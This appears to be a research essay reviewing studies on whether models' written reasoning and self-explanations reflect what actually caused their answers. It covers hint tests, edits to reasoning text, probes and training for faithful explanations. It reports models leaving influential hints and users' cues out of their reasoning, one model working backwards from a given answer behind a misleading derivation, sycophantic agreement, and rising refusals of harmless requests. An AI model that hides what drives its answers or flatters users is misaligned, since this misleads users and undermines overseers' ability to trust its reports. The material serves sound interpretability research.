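Reasoning that a model writes before its answer can influence that answer, because it becomes part of the model's input. Suppose a model is deciding whether to approve a loan for a woman who earns £2,400 a month. It adds up her rent and repayments, writes "Her outgoings are £2,100" and refuses. If a tester changes that figure to £900 and has the model continue from there, it may approve the loan. Changing the figure in an explanation written after the refusal would not change the refusal.

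The reasoning a model writes can help cause its answer without describing how the model reached it. Similarly, a shopping list helps a cook make dinner, but you couldn't learn from it how the cook made the sauce.

### Written steps as stored state

Levy and colleagues describe reasoning text as stored state, which in computer science means the information a process needs to continue. They compare a model to a person in a room with a problem on a whiteboard. Every ten seconds, the person's memory resets to what it was when they entered the room. Between resets, they can read the board, think and add one word. They might do several sums in their head and write down only the result, or use abbreviations that nobody else understands. A visitor who read the board afterwards would see the words that made the solution possible but could still misunderstand how the person reached it.

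In a shorter version of the argument, Levy and colleagues add that the person should re-read the board from the top each time and redo the thinking behind every word. This is closer to a real model, which can use its internal states from earlier positions as well as the words. But those states cannot carry a long calculation on their own, because a result the model reaches in its top layers can return to the bottom layers only as a written token.

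Their mathematical example is the Catalan numbers, a sequence that appears in many counting problems and begins 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, 42. To find the next term, multiply the first term so far by the last, the second by the second to last, and so on, then add up the products. After 14, this gives

(1 × 14) + (1 × 5) + (2 × 2) + (5 × 1) + (14 × 1) = 42

A program that follows this rule and writes down each term uses 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14 to compute 42. Those numbers are causes of its answer, but they do not show how it got from them to 42. Another program might multiply the latest term by (4n + 2) ÷ (n + 2), where n is that term's position, counting from 0. For 14 this is 14 × 18 ÷ 6, which is also 42, and the program would write the same list. Changing the 5 in the list to a 6 would distinguish the two programs, because the first would then answer 44 and the second would still answer 42.

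The list may also leave out steps. Levy and colleagues imagine a program that computes two terms at a time and writes only the second, so its list would be 1, 5, 42. The program recomputes the missing terms whenever it needs them.

A language model's explanation can leave out more, because the model often computes an answer in several ways at once, as Claude did when it added 36 and 59. In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) suggest that a model dividing 24 by 3 may recall the answer, recognise an entry in the eight times table and compute the division, all at the same time. Its text might describe only a long division. They require an explanation to mention only the causally important operations.

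### Whether the words mean the same to the model

Levy and colleagues also warn that a model may not use words with the meanings a reader gives them. A program could store each Catalan number with 10 added and subtract the 10 before every calculation. Its stored list would be 11, 11, 12, 15, 24, 52, which looks wrong, but the program would still report the correct answer, 42. Similarly, a model might use "I need to reconsider this approach" to mark something other than reconsidering.

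The words a reasoning model writes before its answer could lose their English meaning and become a private code, because developers often train these models only on whether the final answer is right. But the models first learned from a vast amount of ordinary text, in which later sentences usually follow from what earlier ones mean. Levy and colleagues accept that a private code might go against that pattern or take extra computation.

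Researchers can look for a private code by paraphrasing the reasoning and letting the model continue from the new wording. According to *Lie to Me* (2026), Lanham and colleagues ran this test on Claude models in 2023. Paraphrased reasoning often still helps a model reach the right answer, which counts against codes that depend on exact wording. If "I need to reconsider this approach" were a secret marker, "perhaps I should try another way" would probably not work in its place.

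But a paraphrase normally keeps the numbers, so it would not expose the program that adds 10. A tester could expose it by giving it the true terms, 1, 1, 2, 5 and 14. The program would subtract 10 from each and answer 82, whereas a program that reads the numbers literally would answer 42. The equivalent test for a language model is to change an intermediate result and check whether the new answer follows from the change on an ordinary reading. Checking only that the answer changes is not enough, because a coded number also affects the answer.

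The words in a model's written reasoning sometimes seem to matter little to its performance. Barez and colleagues describe experiments in which adding meaningless tokens, such as dots, let models solve problems they had previously failed. In others, models trained on corrupted reasoning did about as well as models trained on correct reasoning. Any extra token gives the model more internal states to compute with. The blog post *On Anthropomorphizing Token Traces* summarises an argument by Kambhampati and colleagues that this extra computation is a more plausible source of the benefit than human-like thought. However, the experiments with dots worked best after special training, so they show that a model can do without meaningful words, but not that most models do.

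### Hints that the reasoning leaves out

In the most common test of reasoning text, researchers add a hint to a question, check that it changes the model's answer, and see whether the reasoning mentions the hint. They call the result faithfulness. It measures one part of accuracy, which is whether the text includes a cause the researchers already know about.

Turpin and colleagues made the method well known in 2023 with GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0. They arranged the multiple-choice examples in a prompt so that the right option always had the same letter. The models then often chose that letter for a new question, even when it was wrong, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. According to Barez and colleagues, the reasoning never mentioned the pattern and gave detailed arguments for whichever option the model had picked.

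Those models were not trained to reason at length. In 2025 Chen and colleagues at Anthropic tested two models that were, using hints such as a statement that the answer was C. Barez and colleagues report that Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%. Chua and Evans found that DeepSeek-R1 mentioned hints 59% of the time, compared with 7% for DeepSeek-V3, which lacks this training.

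How often a model mentions a hint also depends on the hint. *Lie to Me* describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers on 445 logic puzzles, in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints and fewer than 2% of helpful ones. Perhaps the model comments on harmful hints because they conflict with the rest of the puzzle, which helpful ones don't. A single percentage for all hints therefore means little.

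Written reasoning can also present cause and effect in the wrong order. Barez and colleagues describe a case in which researchers gave a Claude model a trigonometry problem and told it that the answer was 4. The model wrote a derivation that went through the value 0.8 and ended at 4. When the researchers traced its internal states, they found that it had worked backwards from the hint, dividing 4 by 5 to get the 0.8 it needed. This is worse than an omission, because a reader who checked the derivation would form a false belief about where the answer came from.

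### Measurements on 2026 models

More recent models still leave much of what influences them out of their written reasoning. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models with public weights, including DeepSeek V4 Pro, GLM 5.2 and Kimi K2.6. They planted a cue about what the user would like to read, rather than a hint about the right answer. In one scenario, about a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees, the cue showed which side the user favoured.

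They varied where the cue appeared and how explicit it was. It was either in the user's message or in the result of a tool, such as a search of the user's emails, and it either stated the preference outright or left the model to infer it from raw material, such as a browsing history. For answers that took the user's side, they then checked whether the reasoning recorded a decision to tailor the answer. This is a stricter standard than mentioning the cue, since the reasoning can mention that the user is conservative without stating that the answer will be tailored to the user's politics.

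All 15 models recorded such a decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when it came from the user's message, and less often when they had to infer the cue. The gap between user and tool ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for an OLMo model with 32 billion weights. Gema and colleagues asked 11 of the models which side each cue pointed to, and all of them were right more than 80% of the time, so poor reading doesn't explain these differences. Instructing the models to name every source and say how it shaped the answer didn't reliably help. It narrowed the gap between user and tool in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because the models more often followed cues in the user's message without saying so.

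In some of these answers, the reasoning may not mention the cue because the cue had no influence. Each question had only two sides, and between 43% and 58% of the answers took the side the cue favoured, so a model could easily have taken that side without the cue's influence. The researchers kept only cases where the model had not committed itself in a run without the cue, but one run is weak evidence of what it would usually do. If cues from tools influence fewer answers, a larger share of the matches will be coincidences, and leaving the cue out of the reasoning will be accurate. This could explain part of the very large gap in the OLMo model, which seldom followed cues from tools. Rerunning each question many times without the cue would show how much of the gap it explains.

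The absolute rates also depend on which model judges the reasoning. A second judging model found more recorded decisions in each of the 15 models, although it confirmed the main differences.

### Whether leaving out a hint makes the reasoning false

In *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025), Zaman and Srivastava object that hint tests confuse an incomplete account with a false one. They used three hints: a sentence attributing the answer to a Stanford professor, an answer given in a data tag, and black squares marking the suggested option. When three small models switched to the hinted option, their reasoning did not mention the hint in at least 80% of cases, which matches earlier findings. But when Zaman and Srivastava replaced that reasoning with three dots, the answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many of their settings, and in up to 60% for one model. In those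 cases the reasoning had helped produce the answer even though it never mentioned the hint.

They then measured how much of the hint's effect passed through the reasoning. Suppose the professor recommends option B. The model writes one piece of reasoning with the hint in front of it and another without. The experimenters can mix and match:

direct effect = P(B | question with hint, reasoning written without it) − P(B | plain question, reasoning written without it)

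indirect effect = P(B | plain question, reasoning written with the hint) − P(B | plain question, reasoning written without it)

Suppose answer B has a 10% probability when the question contains no hint and the reasoning was written without one. If swapping in reasoning written with the hint raises this to 40%, the hint's indirect effect, meaning its influence through the reasoning, is 30 percentage points. With the professor hint, the indirect effect was clearly above zero for all three small models on all three sets of questions, although the reasoning did not mention the professor. With the data tag, the direct effect, which bypasses the reasoning, was usually larger, as expected if the model simply copied the answer rather than reaching it through the reasoning.

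The model used to check whether reasoning mentioned a hint made many errors, so some of the reasoning it classified as "silent" may have mentioned the hint. Zaman and Srivastava repeated the test with dots on reasoning that contained none of the hint's words and reached the same conclusion.

They also generated many replies to each question. When a Gemma 3 model was given the professor hint, the chance that at least one of 16 replies mentioned it was close to 90%. They take this as a sign that a single reply leaves the hint out because it is a compressed account. But a 13% chance of a mention in each reply would be enough to produce that figure (1 − 0.87^16 ≈ 89%), and a user normally sees only one reply. For the other two hints, extra replies made little difference in the small models.

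Zaman and Srivastava are right that an omission is not a falsehood. If the model writes that B is correct because copper conducts electricity, that thought may have helped to produce the answer. But it is a poor explanation of why the model chose B over A, because the model would have chosen A without the professor's hint. Measurements of indirect effects make this clearer, since they show that a hint can affect the answer through the reasoning even when the reasoning gives no sign of the hint.

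### Cutting and editing the steps

Unlike hint tests, which change the question, some experiments change only the written reasoning, to test directly whether it affects the answer. In 2023 Lanham and colleagues cut reasoning short, added mistakes to it and replaced it with filler. According to Barez and colleagues, Lanham's team found that models often gave the same answer anyway and that larger models depended less on their written reasoning.

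If a model gives the same answer after part of its written reasoning is removed, it may still have used that part originally. Suppose a model writes "144 = 12 × 12" before giving the square root of 144, and still answers 12 when someone deletes that step. The step may have had no effect, or the model may have used it originally and relied on a memorised fact once it was gone. A changed answer can also mislead, because the edited text may be so unlike anything the model would write that the model behaves erratically.

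Models sometimes correct mistakes in their written reasoning without saying so. In one example, the model writes that the longest side of a triangle is 16, when it should be 13, and then uses 13 in the next step. Someone who followed the text literally would get the wrong answer, so the model must have done at least part of the calculation outside the text.

In *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) cut a model's reasoning after each sentence, without rewriting it, and forced an immediate answer. They tested three models on problems in mathematics, logic and science. Confidence in the final answer usually jumped at a single sentence, which they call the commitment boundary. In GPT-OSS, a model with 20 billion weights, this jump was typically 4.6 times as large as the next largest. The boundary came after 43% to 68% of the reasoning in GPT-OSS, depending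 on the problems, and after 13% to 23% in a Gemma 4 model.

Before the boundary, models often settled on one answer and then switched to another. After it, they kept writing sentences that seemed to doubt or recheck the answer, but the answer hardly ever changed. To test this further, Scalena and colleagues changed some numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning on competition mathematics by 1 to 5.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer survived changes up to the boundary | Answer survived changes after the boundary |
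|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The early numbers clearly mattered. The comparison exaggerates how much more they mattered than the later ones, though, because the researchers kept the correct early text when they changed later numbers, but removed everything after the boundary when they changed early numbers. Changing half of the numbers in the later text still altered 28% of the answers. A check that finds no mistake leaves the answer unchanged, but it might have changed the answer if it had found one.

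Scalena and colleagues counted any new answer as a change, so their results show that the model used the numbers but not that it treated them as correct. They also kept only cases where reasoning had made the model much more confident, so the results provide little evidence about questions a model can answer immediately.

### Tasks that need written steps and tasks that do not

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared the reasoning of two large models on MMLU-Redux, which mostly requires recalling facts, and on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps. At each point in the reasoning, the researchers predicted the model's final answer by applying a probe to its internal states and, separately, by making it answer early. They also gave the text so far to another model and asked which answer, if any, the text had indicated.

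On the recall questions, the probe could often predict the answer from the start, well before the text revealed it, but the models kept writing as though the answer were still undecided. On the science questions, the probe's predictions started near chance and improved gradually, along with predictions from the text. Boppana and colleagues measured the difference between how quickly the probe and the reader improved, where 0 means they improved at the same rate. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the recall questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For the 120-billion-weight version of GPT-OSS, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so difficulty is not the only factor. Scalena and colleagues found that the choice of model mattered more than difficulty.

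Reversals such as "wait, that's wrong" also carried some information, since they appeared almost exclusively in responses where the probe showed a large change in the predicted answer. It was less clear that the change happened at the same moment as the words. This is compatible with the seemingly idle rechecks that Scalena and colleagues found, because the same phrase can accompany a real change of answer early on and a routine check later, and a reader cannot tell which it is from the phrase alone.

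When a model can answer without written steps, its written reasoning need not be accurate or even coherent. The post *LLMs struggle to verbalize their internal reasoning* gives an extreme example. Two small models were rewarded for good moves in an invented game on a 4 × 4 board, in which a piece can capture only when it moves from certain squares. The models could reason as they liked before moving. Both learned to play, but their reasoning about the rules was incoherent or wrong, and one kept writing that it did not know the rules. Both had also learned the game when they had to move without writing anything first. They did not need the text to play well, so rewarding good moves did not train them to write reasoning that made sense.

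When each step of a problem depends on the one before and the chain is too long for one pass through the model's layers, the model has to pass some intermediate results through the tokens it writes. If it leaves them out, it will usually fail. Barez and colleagues acknowledge this argument and conclude that researchers should judge reasoning task by task. A tester can check whether a task needs written steps by making the model answer immediately, many times, and comparing its accuracy with and without the steps. If accuracy collapses without them, replacing the steps with dots can show whether the model needed those particular words or only the extra computation.

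This also limits what hint experiments can establish. A hint makes a hard question easy because the model can copy the answer without working it out. The model may have needed written work to solve the trigonometry problem, but it no longer needed the derivation once the prompt contained "4". A low rate of mentioning hints is therefore strong evidence about reasoning the model didn't need, but much weaker evidence about a long calculation with no hint to copy.

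Even when a model needs to write out its reasoning, the text can leave out a cause of its answer. Suppose a model adds up forty transactions to find an applicant's outgoings, then refuses her application. It probably needs to write down running totals, and those totals are good evidence of how it reached £2,100. But it can judge in one pass whether £2,100 is too much for someone who earns £2,400, and her postcode could influence that judgement without appearing anywhere in the text. The written reasoning can therefore be poor evidence of why the model refused her.

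Barez and colleagues imagine a medical model that reaches a diagnosis by matching a patient to similar cases and then writes out the textbook argument for it. A doctor could use that argument to check whether the diagnosis is justified, but would learn nothing from it about when the matching is likely to go wrong. Barez and colleagues also examined 1,000 recent papers on chain of thought and found that 21.7% relied on the text as an account of the model's computation. The share was 40% among the 35 medical papers.

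Whether a question needs written steps also depends on the model. Boppana and colleagues ran the recall questions on versions of DeepSeek-R1 from 1.5 billion to 671 billion weights. In the largest, the probe could predict the answer almost from the start of the reasoning, while in the smallest it began near chance and improved sharply only in the second half. So even if a test shows that a small model depends on its written steps for a question, a larger model may not.

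## Training a model so that its statements and its behaviour agree

Suppose a bank's model tells applicants "I don't take postcodes into account", but tests show that it does. The bank could train the model to state that postcodes affect its decisions, or train it to stop using them. Anscombe's *Intention* illustrates the difference with a man who shops from a list while a detective follows him and writes down everything he buys. If the detective's list doesn't match the basket, the mistake is in the list, whereas a mismatch with the shopper's own list is a mistake in what he bought.

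*Position* proposes rewarding a model when the traits it declares describe its behaviour. A model could earn that reward by changing either the traits it declares or its behaviour, so training for agreement does not by itself settle whether the model's statements report its behaviour or guide it.

Without training to make them agree, a model's statements and behaviour often differ. *Principled Under Pressure* (2026) studies models that judge an action wrong when asked as observers but take it when they are the agent in the same situation. In *Strangers to Themselves*, Blandfort and Pawar (2026) asked models to predict their own conduct, such as how often they would abandon a correct answer when a user objected. The correlation between these predictions and what the models did was only 0.04. Showing the models the exact test questions raised it to 0.24, but predictions about "capable AI agents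 in general" matched the models' behaviour just as well, at 0.28, so the models were mostly describing AI assistants in general rather than themselves.

### Rewarding explanations that name what changed the answer

Cheah, Siegel and colleagues (2026), in *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness*, reward a model for mentioning a factor if and only if it changed the answer:

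1. The model answers a question, such as whether Jordan stayed late to finish a colleague's report in order to be helpful or to take credit.
2. The researchers insert a word, such as "secretly", or a hint about which answer a teacher favours. The model answers again.
3. If the answer changes, they label the insertion as influential.
4. The model explains its second answer, and a program checks whether the explanation mentions the insertion.
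5. The model earns a reward of 1 for mentioning an influential insertion or leaving out one that made no difference, and 0 otherwise.

Half of the insertions are influential, so a model that always mentions them, or never does, earns the reward only half the time. Faithfulness here means the correlation between whether an insertion is influential and whether the model mentions it, which measures the accuracy of the mentions. For inserted words, it reached 0.54 in a Llama model and 0.40 in a Qwen model, each with 8 billion weights.

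They also trained models just to answer yes or no when asked whether an insertion had changed their answer. The models learned to do this about as well, with correlations of 0.54 and 0.55 for inserted words, but their explanations still left out the influential words, so a model can evidently learn to detect an influence without learning to mention it. For hints, the paper reports the same pair of scores, 0.664 and 0.607, for both kinds of training, so at least one pair is probably a mistake.

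A model may learn to state something in its reasoning and still leave it out of its answer. In *Did the Model Use That?*, Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026) required models to end each answer with a line naming what they had relied on. Nine of eleven frontier models credited a user's suggestion in at most 31% of the cases where it had changed their answer. GPT-5.5 credited 55% of the suggestions that had changed its answer, but also 23% of the suggestions that had made no difference.

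To train smaller models, Zhou and colleagues ran each question four more times without the suggestion. They then corrected only the last line of the model's original reply and trained the model on the corrected reply. In a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights, accuracy rose from 49% to 86% (guessing would score 50%). When they instead trained the model to acknowledge the suggestion in its reasoning, accuracy reached 74% in the reasoning but stayed at 50% in the final line, so that training would not have helped users of services that hide the reasoning.

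### How far the improvement spreads

In *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, Hase and Potts (2026) reward a model for reasoning that helps another model predict its answer to a changed question. If the reasoning doesn't help, the first model rewrites it to state what influenced the answer, and Hase and Potts train that model towards the new version and away from the old one.

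In one example, training changed the model's explanation but did not stop it from flattering the user. The user had eaten the doughnut her husband was saving and said she thought it was no big deal. Before training, the model agreed with her, and its reasoning treated the matter as minor. After training, it still agreed, but its reasoning called the act inconsiderate and added "I will adjust my response to align with your perspective".

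The training improved predictions by 35 points on questions with planted hints of this kind, but by only 2 points on ordinary benchmark questions and variations on them. Hase and Potts trained a separate model for each setting, so the 2-point gain came from training directly on ordinary questions. They saw no transfer from one setting to the other. On two of the four sets of ordinary questions, the gain came from the model's answers becoming easier to predict rather than from better reasoning, so a reward meant to improve the explanation had changed the behaviour.

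Even among hints, the improvement was uneven, with the score rising from 34% to 72% for hints in favour of an option but only from 53% to 57% for hints against one, such as a comment marking it as incorrect. Cheah and colleagues likewise found little transfer between inserted words and hints. When Zhou and colleagues trained a model only on users' suggestions, it became worse at crediting other sources. A planted hint is easy to learn about because the same sort of sentence matters each time, whereas an ordinary question has no single known factor to look for.

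Karvonen and colleagues trained models on more varied data, taken from their experiments on surprising behaviour in real conversations. They showed a model its own conversation and asked whether a particular edit to the prompt would have changed what it did. They trained a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights on about 37,000 such questions and a Qwen3.5 model with 397 billion on about 40,000. The larger model had run the experiments on itself, so its improvement could not have come from copying a stronger model.

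Both models improved on new cases, including conversations from a source that the training had not used. They also improved on planted hints, which the training had not targeted, and did roughly as well there as Claude Opus 4.8 reading the same conversations. The improvement generalised more widely than in the hint studies, but the models' accounts of their behaviour were still unreliable. In one test, a user gave an opinion on a moral dispute. Before training, the smaller model always answered that removing the opinion would change its verdict. After training, it gave that answer in 82% of the cases where it was true and 9% of those where it was false. The larger model gave it in only 11% of the cases where it was true, up from none before training.

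Training the models to explain their behaviour in their own words gave mixed results. The larger model's accuracy in crediting hints rose from 59% to 68%, but the smaller model did not improve. On the surprising behaviour, both models' explanations became specific and confident but were often wrong. Users normally ask "Why did you do that?", which requires the model to find the cause itself rather than judge a possible cause supplied in the yes-or-no question.

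### Training in both directions

Pres, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Self-CTRL*, can train either the statement or the behaviour. In their main experiment they used a Llama model with 8 billion weights:

1. In one conversation, the model describes how it handles a type of request, such as requests that encourage discrimination. It has to state what it will write, what it won't and under what conditions.
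2. In a separate conversation, it responds to a request of that type without seeing its description.
3. A panel of model judges scores whether the response fits the description.
4. To train the explanation, the researchers compare several descriptions with one response and reward those that fit it. To train the behaviour, they compare several responses with one description and reward those that comply with it.

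They measured predictive value with the simulatability score NSG, and safety with HarmBench, a standard set of harmful requests.

| Training | NSG | Harmful requests that succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| None | −0.09 | 15% |
| Behaviour only | −0.29 | 0.5% |
| Both | 0.66 | 3.5% |
| Explanation only | 0.81 | fewer than 15%, but the smallest reduction |

When another model used the descriptions to write requests that the model should refuse, the model refused 36% of them before explanation training and 92% after. Behaviour training made the model much safer, but it also raised refusals of harmless requests from 1% to 10%. It rewarded responses for following the model's stated rules, but those rules did not become useful for predicting what the model would do. Pres and colleagues suggest that the rules were still vague, so a reader might interpret them differently from the judges.

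Training can also easily produce agreement that is worthless. A model that says it refuses everything, and does, is perfectly consistent. In early attempts, models often ended up saying that they followed the principle "be safe" in every situation, which hardly any behaviour would contradict. Pres and colleagues had to demand specific descriptions and penalise refusals that the stated rule did not require.

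A simpler experiment used 100 imaginary coins, each with its own chance of landing heads. The researchers trained a model to produce realistic flips of every coin, but never told it the odds for half of them. They then rewarded it for stating odds that matched its own flips of 40 of those coins. They measured the match with R², which is 1 if the stated odds are exactly right and 0 if they are no better than giving the average every time. R² on the 10 remaining coins rose from 0.24 to 0.64, so the model had learned something more general than the 40 correct answers. Training the model on the true odds of the 40 coins raised R² about as high.

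### Explanations that keep up with later changes

Training a model to describe itself can make the description out of date, because the training also changes the model. When Blandfort and Pawar trained models on records of their own behaviour, the models got better at predicting that behaviour, but the behaviour also shifted, so the trained models were partly describing themselves as they were before training. Cheah and colleagues acknowledge the same risk in their method, which labels each insertion by its effect on the untrained model.

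Guo, Ruis and colleagues (2026), in *Introspective Coupling*, found that a model's explanations can stay accurate as its behaviour changes. They trained a Qwen3 model to say how its answer would change if a hint were removed, using the original model's behaviour to determine the correct explanation. They also penalised it for behaving differently from the original, but its behaviour still shifted somewhat. Where the old and new behaviour called for different explanations, the model's explanation matched the new behaviour 79% of the time, although it had been trained only on explanations of the old behaviour. The figure was 82% for moral judgements about users' stories and 63% for refusals that depended on a user's stated role.

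Without the penalty, the behaviour shifted further and the explanations fitted the original model better than the current one. Guo and colleagues think that the training examples have to stay close to the model's current behaviour for its explanations and behaviour to become linked. When they deliberately corrupted the examples, the effect disappeared once only about 60% of them agreed with the current behaviour. Their account is incomplete, since a test of different training speeds gave some evidence against it.

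Researchers also trained the model to give set answers to nonsense questions, without explanations. It then correctly explained how a hint affected its answer in 90.5% of cases. A model trained on the explanations but not on the nonsense questions predicted those effects no better than chance. The first model's ability to explain itself had therefore extended to behaviour it acquired from other training, although each of these models learned to explain itself on only one narrow kind of task.

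### A report, a reliable indicator or a learned coincidence

Explainer C, which always prints "postcode", would look much more accurate if someone corrected it after every mistake. If the loan program's two weights were swapped, C would keep printing "postcode" until the next correction, then switch to "income". The program's behaviour would affect C's output only through the person correcting it. Training can likewise leave a model with a statement that was right when training ended but doesn't change when the behaviour does. The statement then stays accurate only as long as the behaviour happens to match it.

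Training can also teach a model to make statements that are usually true but aren't based on the behaviour they describe. Suppose a model follows users' suggestions mainly on hard questions, and training teaches it to write "I relied on your suggestion" whenever a question is hard. The sentence would usually be true. But if developers later trained the model to ignore suggestions, it would still write the sentence on hard questions. Rubin and colleagues cite evidence that a model's accurate statements about its internal signals can similarly depend on information that is only correlated with those signals, and that training with direct interventions on the signals reduces the problem.

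The results of Karvonen and colleagues are compatible with an indicator of this sort. They trained a second model on the same data about the first, and it predicted the first model's behaviour as well as the first model did. Both may simply have learned how the first model tends to behave. *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (2025) found instead that a model learned to explain itself better than other models learned to explain it, even when those models were more capable. Karvonen and colleagues used the same two model families as one part of that research and are unsure why the results differ.

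A tie between the two models would not prove that the statements are ungrounded, since explainer B is grounded without having privileged access. A better test is to change the first model's behaviour after the training. Its predictions will change with the behaviour if they are grounded, but will go out of date, as the second model's will, if they rest on learned facts about the old behaviour.

Guo and colleagues' models mostly passed a test of this kind. The researchers also copied internal states from one question to another that had the same hint, but where the model responded to the hint differently. States that strongly affected the answer when copied usually strongly affected the explanation too, with a correlation of 0.89. Some correlation would arise in any model that has to read the question both to answer and to explain, and it was 0.53 in the model trained without the penalty.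 The difference suggests that the penalty led the model to use more of the same computation for answering and explaining.

To state what it would answer without the hint, the model may work through the question while disregarding the hint, using the same weights that would produce the real answer. A change in those weights would then change both the statement and the answer. If so, the statement is a grounded report of how the model is disposed to respond, though not a memory of what happened when it answered. Nobody has published a comparable test for the models that Cheah, Zhou, Hase and their co-workers trained. These models' statements may be reports too, but so far the evidence only supports calling them reliable indicators for the kinds of influence the models were trained on.

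### Statements that the behaviour has to follow

The grounding test assumes that the statement should depend on the behaviour. Behaviour training instead makes the behaviour depend on the statement, much as the shopper's purchases depend on his list. In *Authority and Estrangement* (2001), the philosopher Richard Moran discusses Sartre's example of a gambler who has resolved to stop. The gambler can treat his resolution as evidence of what he will do, though his record makes that evidence weak. Or he can make up his mind and say "I won't gamble tonight". Moran calls a statement an avowal when the speaker makes it by considering what to believe or do, rather than by observing himself. If the gambler then goes to the casino, the fault lies in his conduct rather than his statement.

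A model's statement "I won't write arguments for discrimination" could have the same role as the gambler's decision, which is supposed to keep him away from the casino. But Pres and colleagues did not show that a model's stated rule guides its responses. The model responds without seeing the rule, and training makes the two agree. A control model, rewarded by a judge with no stated rule, did slightly better on one of their tests. To show that the rule matters, researchers would have to change what the model states and see whether its behaviour changes to match.

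In *Introspective Interpretability*, Belinda Li defines an introspective model partly by the dependence between its statements and its behaviour. In her view, training a medical model to say that it ignores users' suggestions should also make it ignore them more. An experiment with an assistant called Pangolin suggests that this can happen, since training a model on sentences saying that Pangolin speaks German led the model to respond in German.

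Muhammad explains in *From Reasons to Reason-Shaped Prose* that, for the philosopher Robert Brandom, to give a reason is to take on a commitment. Other people can work out what follows from it and challenge the speaker, who must then defend the claim or withdraw it. On this view, a clerk who says "I refused because of the missed payment" is committed to treating similar applicants alike and to reconsidering if the bank recorded the payment wrongly. The applicant can hold her to that even if she actually refused because she disliked him.

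Muhammad tried this standard on a Claude Sonnet model in November 2025. The model argued against banning AI boyfriends and girlfriends, partly because they offered "genuine comfort". Muhammad then told it to assume that long-term studies had found worse mental health among users. The model acknowledged the conflict and called a ban more defensible in that case, but never withdrew its claim about comfort. Muhammad concludes that the model described revising its view but did not revise it. That is a harsh reading of a single conversation, because the studies were hypothetical and a careful person might also have given a conditional answer. A stronger test would give the model real evidence and check whether its later answers still relied on the abandoned claim.

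### Whether anyone can hold a model to its word

Many people would object that a model cannot make commitments, because nobody can hold it to account. In the online discussion *Does AI reasoning imply responsibility?*, one participant points out that language models cannot make amends or suffer penalties and do not persist as a single thing. *Asymmetric Communication* draws on Brandom's theory to argue that taking on commitments requires people who can assess one another, whereas a model only produces sentences whose standing people then decide. *Saying More Than They Know* (2026) warns that readers build further conclusions on overstated claims for which the speaker will never have to answer.

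The objection is right about the model itself. A user can point out a contradiction and get a correction, but the correction normally lasts only until the conversation ends. Fear of losing a customer's trust might restrain a clerk, but it does not restrain a model in the same way. Current models make no commitments if a commitment requires a speaker who can bear the consequences of breaking it.

But someone else can take on the commitment. Passengers can hold a railway company to its timetable, and a bank can likewise take responsibility for its model's sentence "I don't take postcodes into account". The bank can test whether the sentence is true, retrain the model if it isn't, and compensate applicants whom the model has wrongly refused. Muhammad warns institutions against using a model's explanations to shift responsibility. An applicant who reads the sentence therefore needs to know whether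 the bank has taken responsibility for it. If it hasn't, the sentence is only a claim about how the model behaves, and she can't hold anyone to it.

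## How to read a model's explanation of itself

A refused loan applicant who reads the model's explanation, "I refused because you missed your March payment," can judge whether a missed payment is a good reason to refuse a loan, try to find out whether it changed the decision, or accept the explanation without checking it. The same explanation can be good enough for one of these purposes and useless for another.

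### As an argument for the answer

Suppose a model answers that the sum of two odd numbers is always even. It explains that any odd number is twice a whole number plus 1, so the sum is (2a + 1) + (2b + 1) = 2(a + b + 1), which is even. Anyone who can follow the algebra can check this proof, and it is sound whether the model remembered the answer, guessed it or tried a few examples. A reader who only wants to know whether the answer is right can ignore how the model reached it.

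An applicant can check some explanations of a loan refusal in the same way. If the model writes that she earns £2,400 a month, spends £2,100 and would have to repay £350, she can confirm the figures and see that she would be £50 short.

But most arguments outside mathematics, unlike the proof about odd numbers, can fail because of something they leave out. The case for refusing the loan fails if one of the applicant's existing debts ends next month. A model that has just refused her is also likely to list the points against her, so she can ask it for the best case for approval and compare the two. *From Plausible to Actionable* (Herrewijnen, Muscato et al., 2026) suggests something similar for medicine, where a model would set out the evidence for and against each possible diagnosis and leave the decision to the doctor. Even Sarkar, who denies that such text explains the model, thinks it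 can help users evaluate an answer.

An argument only helps a reader who can judge it. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that technical vocabulary may convince a patient when a doctor would notice faulty reasoning. They also cite studies in which people found models' explanations persuasive even when the answers were wrong. If a model writes that people with a missed payment are three times as likely to default, a loan applicant can't check that from the explanation alone, so she has to either look it up or trust the model.

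### As a hypothesis about the cause

An explanation also tells the reader which part of the input to change in a counterfactual test. The bank, or anyone else who can run the model on the same input, can test the missed payment as follows (the numbers are invented):

1. Write down the claim before seeing any results: "The missed March payment made a refusal more likely."
2. Recover the model's exact input, including the bank's instructions and the applicant's file. Leave out the refusal and the explanation, because a model that can see its earlier answer tends to stick to it.
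3. Make a copy and change one line of the file from "March: missed" to "March: paid on time".
4. Run each version 30 times with the same settings and count the refusals.

The model refuses in 24 of 30 runs with the original file (80%) and in 9 of 30 with the edited one (30%).

Another 30 runs of each version would give slightly different counts. A standard formula estimates how far the measured difference may be from the true one:

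margin = 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n)

Here p₁ and p₂ are the two refusal rates and n is the number of runs of each version. The margin is 22 points, so the true difference is probably between 28 and 72 points. If the counts had been 20 and 17, the difference would have been 10 points with a margin of 24, which is compatible with no effect. Reliably detecting a true difference of 10 points takes several hundred runs of each version.

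Herrewijnen and colleagues warn against treating single runs as definitive. Here, a user who ran each version once would see a refusal followed by an approval only 56% of the time (0.8 × 0.7), even though the missed payment has a large effect.

The edit altered the payment record, but it also removed the word "missed", and Herrewijnen and colleagues note that even removing a comma can change a model's output. The tester can run more versions to separate the effects of the two changes.

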